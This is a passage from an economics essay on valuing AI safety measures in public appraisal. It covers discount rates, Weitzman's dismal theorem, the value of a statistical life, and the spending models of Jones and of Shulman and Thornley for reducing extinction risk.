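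The last row shows that the answer also depends on tax policy. Chen assumes that waste and administration use up part of the money the government transfers, 15 percent at a tax rate of 30 percent. The households still end up 11 percent better off than before, and the value of the measure falls by more than half because they need it less. Transfers work better still in a larger boom. In Chen's extreme case, total consumption rises tenfold, but household consumption halves without transfers. With a 30 percent tax, household consumption would be three and a half times its earlier level, even if more than a quarter of the revenue were lost.

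In the extreme case, the paper also overstates how much an extra dollar gains in value for households whose consumption halves. It gives a factor of 160,000, but with a γ of 4 its own formula gives 2^4, or 16. The larger number comes from using the fall in the households' share and ignoring the growth of the total, which is the opposite of the mistake an appraiser makes by looking only at GDP.

Average consumption is a fair guide to the discount rate if the government will share out the gains from AI. A finance ministry that uses the average is assuming such a policy, whether or not one exists. Without one, the appraiser has to find out who would benefit from a safety measure and how well off they would be at the time.

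## AI safety measures that lower the chance of extinction

If an AI disaster kills everyone, there is no consumption left to compare with a project's benefit, so the project has no beta. Weighting the benefit by consumption doesn't work either. With a γ of 2, an extra euro counts 100 times as much as today if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth. The weight rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, but after extinction nobody can receive the euro, so the benefit is zero. An appraiser who enters extinction as the catastrophe in stress discounting therefore has to multiply an infinite weight by zero, which is undefined.

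### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Climate economists faced this problem first. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much consumption people should give up today for one extra unit that is certain to arrive in about two centuries. Ignoring impatience, the answer is the average of c^−γ over all possible levels of future consumption. This average is finite if log consumption follows a normal distribution with a known spread, but Weitzman assumed that people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations.

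This turns the normal distribution into one with fatter tails. As log consumption falls, the probability of each outcome now shrinks only as a power, while the value of an extra euro grows exponentially. The value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the average value of an extra euro is infinite. More data makes terrible outcomes less likely, but no finite amount of data makes the average finite.

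To get a finite number, Weitzman set a floor under consumption, below which people die. He derived the floor from λ, the value people place on their own survival as a multiple of yearly consumption:

floor = (1 + (γ − 1)λ)^(−1/(γ − 1))

Under the dismal theorem, the value of the sure unit rises without limit as λ rises. Studies of how much people pay for safety suggest a λ of about 100, but Weitzman thought the value of civilisation might be far higher. The table uses a γ of 2 and a 0.1 percent chance that consumption ends up at the floor.

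| λ | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Amount this chance adds to the value of a sure euro | Value of removing this chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | €10 | 0.1 years of consumption |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | €1,000 | 1 year of consumption |

The theorem concerns the third column, which grows with the square of λ, but a measure that prevents extinction belongs in the last column, which grows only in proportion to λ. This is the most extreme case of the earlier distinction between limiting damage and preventing it.

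Weitzman warned that replacing infinity with a large number does not solve the problem, because the number then depends on a limit that nobody knows how to set. Weitzman (2011) told his critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their technical form.

### Replies to the theorem

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) concluded that Weitzman made a valid point about the choice of probability distributions, but that the theorem's conditions are too narrow to cover many uncertain situations. Millner (2013) reviewed this and other criticisms in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*.

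Horowitz and Lange, and separately Karp, objected that only the first euro has an infinite value. Suppose future consumption will equal today's, except for a 1 percent chance that it is zero. With a γ of 2 and no impatience, people should save 13 percent of their consumption for the future, or 6 percent if the chance is 0.1 percent. So they should save a lot, but not everything they have. Millner replies that this assumes the savings are sure to reach the future. If a policy can only change the odds, its total value may be infinite too. With the damage function in Nordhaus's DICE model and one common estimate of the chance of extreme warming, the total value is finite only if γ is below 1.5. Savings are no help if humanity goes extinct, because nobody is left to use them.

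Other critics rejected the fat tails because a different starting assumption about the unknown spread gives thin ones. Physics may also limit warming at any given date, since a very sensitive climate takes very long to heat up. Millner accepts both points but thinks the main problem is that the usual damage functions keep consumption above zero even at temperatures that would boil blood. If there is any chance that consumption reaches zero, expected well-being is minus infinity for any γ of 1 or more. The dispute over tails therefore hardly matters for AI, because anyone who thinks extinction is possible already accepts that consumption could reach zero.

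Millner finds only the third kind of criticism convincing, that the formula for well-being is wrong near zero. A formula that stays finite there removes the infinity, but governments then have to decide how bad a catastrophe is. Asking citizens may not settle this, since Millner shows that adding up their preferences can give society an infinite loss even if every individual's loss is finite, because the few most risk-averse people dominate the total.

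Millner also notes that Weitzman and his critics implicitly judge a society by its average well-being, which is a poor guide when the number of people changes. He prefers critical-level utilitarianism, under which an extra life improves the world only if its well-being exceeds a set level. This approach gives catastrophes less weight.

### The benefits come in the futures that a measure saves

Suppose a measure lowers the chance of extinction from 2 to 1.9 percent. All its benefits come in the 0.1 percent of cases where people survive only because of it. Those people may well be rich, because the AI that could have killed them may also have raised their incomes, as Jones argued in 2024.

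Their consumption determines what a year of life is worth to them in euros. Let u(c) be a person's well-being in a year with consumption c, and let death count as zero. Giving up x euros costs x × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of an extra euro. Raising the chance of living through the year by p gains p × u(c). The most the person would pay is therefore p times

value of a year of life = u(c) / u′(c)

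With Jones's formula for well-being, 7 − 1/c, the value of a year is 7c² − c.

| Consumption (today = 1) | Value of a year of life at the time | Weight of a euro | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.78 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 26 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 108 | 0.06 | 6.75 |

So the benefit does have a beta, again near 2, provided one compares the saved futures with each other and not with extinction. This beta implies a high discount rate, but growth in the value of a year, u(c)/u′(c), offsets it, because multiplying that value by the weight u′(c) gives u(c). Discounting therefore has almost no effect, apart from impatience.

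The value of a year and the discount rate have to be adjusted together. Suppose consumption has quadrupled in 30 years. Keeping the value of a year at 6 and applying the French default rate of 3.2 percent gives 2.3, about a third of the right figure. If the value is raised to 108 but the rate stays the same, the result is 42, six times the right figure.

### What people actually pay for safety

The income elasticity of the value of life is the percentage by which this value rises when income rises by 1 percent. In the model it equals γ plus a small amount, so it should be above 2 if γ is 2. Measured elasticities are much lower. Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The value of a statistical life*, found 0.5 to 0.6. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* (2025) uses an elasticity of 1 and suggests testing 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for poorer ones. *The income elasticity of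 global values of a statistical life* (2018) reports that elasticities tend to be higher in poorer economies, although methods and results vary widely.

An elasticity of 1 is inconsistent with a γ of 2 or more. Perhaps γ is lower than finance ministries assume, at least for choices about safety. Or perhaps the formula holds for large changes in income, while the studies compare people whose incomes differ much less. The OECD warns that its method is especially uncertain at very high incomes, which are the relevant ones after an AI boom.

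At ordinary growth rates, the disagreement matters less than one would expect. The table shows the value of a year of life 40 years from now under the French formulas, with a year of life today set at 100.

| Income elasticity | Growth in value | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.2% | 62 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 2.2% | 55 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 54 |
| 2 | 4.1% | 5.2% | 66 |

The result stays between 54 and 66 whichever elasticity is right. A larger error comes from holding the value of life constant and discounting it at 3.2 percent, which gives 28. The OECD advises analysts to raise the value with income per head before they discount it.

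### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, does without beta and calculates the best level of spending directly. In the model, society faces a single chance of extinction at the end of a period of, say, ten years. Until then, people decide each year what share x of their income to spend on lowering it. The chance that remains is

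q(x) = q₀ × (1 − φ + φ × exp(−αx))

where q₀ is the chance without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how effective the money is. People should spend until the well-being they lose by consuming a little less equals the fall in q times the well-being they expect from the rest of their lives. In terms of x, this condition is

x / (1 − x) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

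Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk of extinction falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. American agencies value a life at about 10 million dollars, or 180 times yearly consumption per person. With a risk of 1 percent and an effectiveness of only 0.01, society should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP on safety (180 × 0.01 × 0.01).

For the full calculation, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half the risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones also sets impatience at 1 percent a year and γ at 2, and counts only people alive today.

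| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 1% risk after ten years | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
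| A future generation as large as today's also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

In the United States, 15.8 percent of GDP is more than $4 trillion a year. Jones compares this with the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He adds that there is little reason to think this was the right amount.

The best level of spending falls to zero if the risk is only 0.1 percent, or if spending is five times less effective than in the baseline. Jones drew 10 million random combinations of the inputs, with risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the draws and zero in 33 percent.

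The best level of spending is zero in about a third of the draws, but a government has to choose one level before it knows which draw describes the world. The level that maximises expected well-being over Jones's ranges is about 11 percent of GDP. This is higher than 8.1 percent, the average of the best levels across draws, because the draws in which spending does a lot of good count for more.

The discount rate has a moderate effect. Discounting the lives at the French default of 3.2 percent, with no growth in their value, lowers the baseline result from 15.8 to 13.5 percent of GDP. With a 7 percent rate, the result is still 9.6 percent of GDP. Economic growth matters little. Jones notes that AI could make future life more valuable, but with a γ of 2, higher consumption alone could raise that value by only about a fifth.

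The model is weakest on the effect of spending. Jones assumes wide ranges for φ and α but has no data to estimate them. Nobody has spent even 1% of GDP on AI safety, let alone 15%, and the smooth curve in the formula may not describe what the money would buy. The stakes in the model are a good reason for a large budget if useful projects exist, but the model cannot show that they do.

### What governments should pay

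In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from a list of projects. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and use the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next century: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. The combined risk is 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1 percent, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

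Their package includes vaccines and protective equipment, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They estimate that it would cost no more than 400 billion dollars over ten years and assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save an expected 181,500 American lives, worth 1.27 trillion dollars at the lowest official figure of 7 million dollars per life. Even if all the benefits arrive after ten years and the discount rate is 7 percent, they are worth 646 billion dollars today, so the package passes a cost-benefit test.

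The inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk. With that estimate, a life valued at 11.8 million dollars and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. Shulman and Thornley also hold the value of a life constant. If they let it grow and discounted it under the French rule, with an elasticity of 1, the 1.27 trillion dollars would be worth about 1.09 trillion today instead of 646 billion.

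The estimate that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points is a judgment. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. A sceptical ministry could reasonably answer that it has no way to check this. The package also mixes very different measures, and AI safety and governance account for at most 10 billion dollars of its cost. On the cautious assumptions, the benefits of that part cover its cost if it lowers the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about one chance in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but no one can measure whether a research programme achieves it.

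Another objection is that official values of life come from small risks, often around one in 10,000. People may pay 1,000 dollars to avoid a risk of that size, but few could pay 100,000 dollars, more than a year's income, to avoid a risk of 1 percent. This matters little for a cut in extinction risk of 0.1 percentage points but more for Jones's baseline, although his model partly allows for it because giving up each further euro for safety hurts people more.

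Neither calculation depends on benefits to future generations. Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80 percent of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive. They advise against basing government policy on the longtermist argument that losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. Many voters reject that premise, and it would justify extreme sacrifices, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, for tiny reductions in risk. People who are not longtermists may still think the end of humanity is worse than the sum of the deaths. Shulman and Thornley account for this by saying that governments should also fund refuges and similar projects as far as today's citizens are willing to pay for them.

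### A fixed chance of extinction in the discount rate

Some economists already include the risk of extinction in the discount rate. The Werkgroep discontovoet points out that the usual welfare formula assumes there will always be future citizens. In his review of climate policy, Nicholas Stern dropped this assumption by adding a constant 0.1 percent a year to the Ramsey rule. This addition is separate from impatience, which Stern set at zero.

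If humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of dying out each year, a benefit due in 100 years has about a 90 percent chance of reaching anyone. Adding 0.1 percentage points to the discount rate accounts for this by reducing the benefit's present value by about 10 percent. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI alone, 10 percent over a century, implies about the same yearly rate, though it also covers disasters that humanity survives but never recovers from. This method is sound for a road or a waste repository as long as the yearly chance of extinction is roughly constant. If most of the danger lies in the next few decades, a constant rate discounts benefits soon after that period too little and very distant ones too much.

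The method cannot value a measure that changes the chance of extinction. An appraiser compares the future with the measure to the future without it, but the discount rate includes the same 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction in both, so the comparison leaves out the improvement. Lowering the rate for the future with the measure doesn't solve this. If a programme cut the yearly chance from 0.1 to 0.09 percent for ten years, every later benefit would be worth about 0.1 percent more, but an appraisal that lists only the benefits of roads and dikes would still omit the value of people being alive.

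The appraiser has to count the lives themselves. The next table shows the result for the same programme, with a year of life again valued at six times yearly consumption and the population held constant. The gain is in years of today's consumption per person.

| Whose lives count | Impatience | Value of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today, for 40 more years | 0% | 0.2 years |
| Everyone, including future generations | 1% | 0.5 years |
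| Everyone, including future generations | 0% | 6 years |

For people alive today, the programme is worth a fifth of a year's consumption. Including everyone who might ever live raises this to six years' consumption, but an impatience rate of one percent a year removes more than nine tenths of the increase. With zero impatience, the result also depends almost entirely on the assumed 0.1 percent annual chance of extinction, because only that chance keeps the value of the future finite. If it were half as large after the programme ended, the six-year figure would roughly double.
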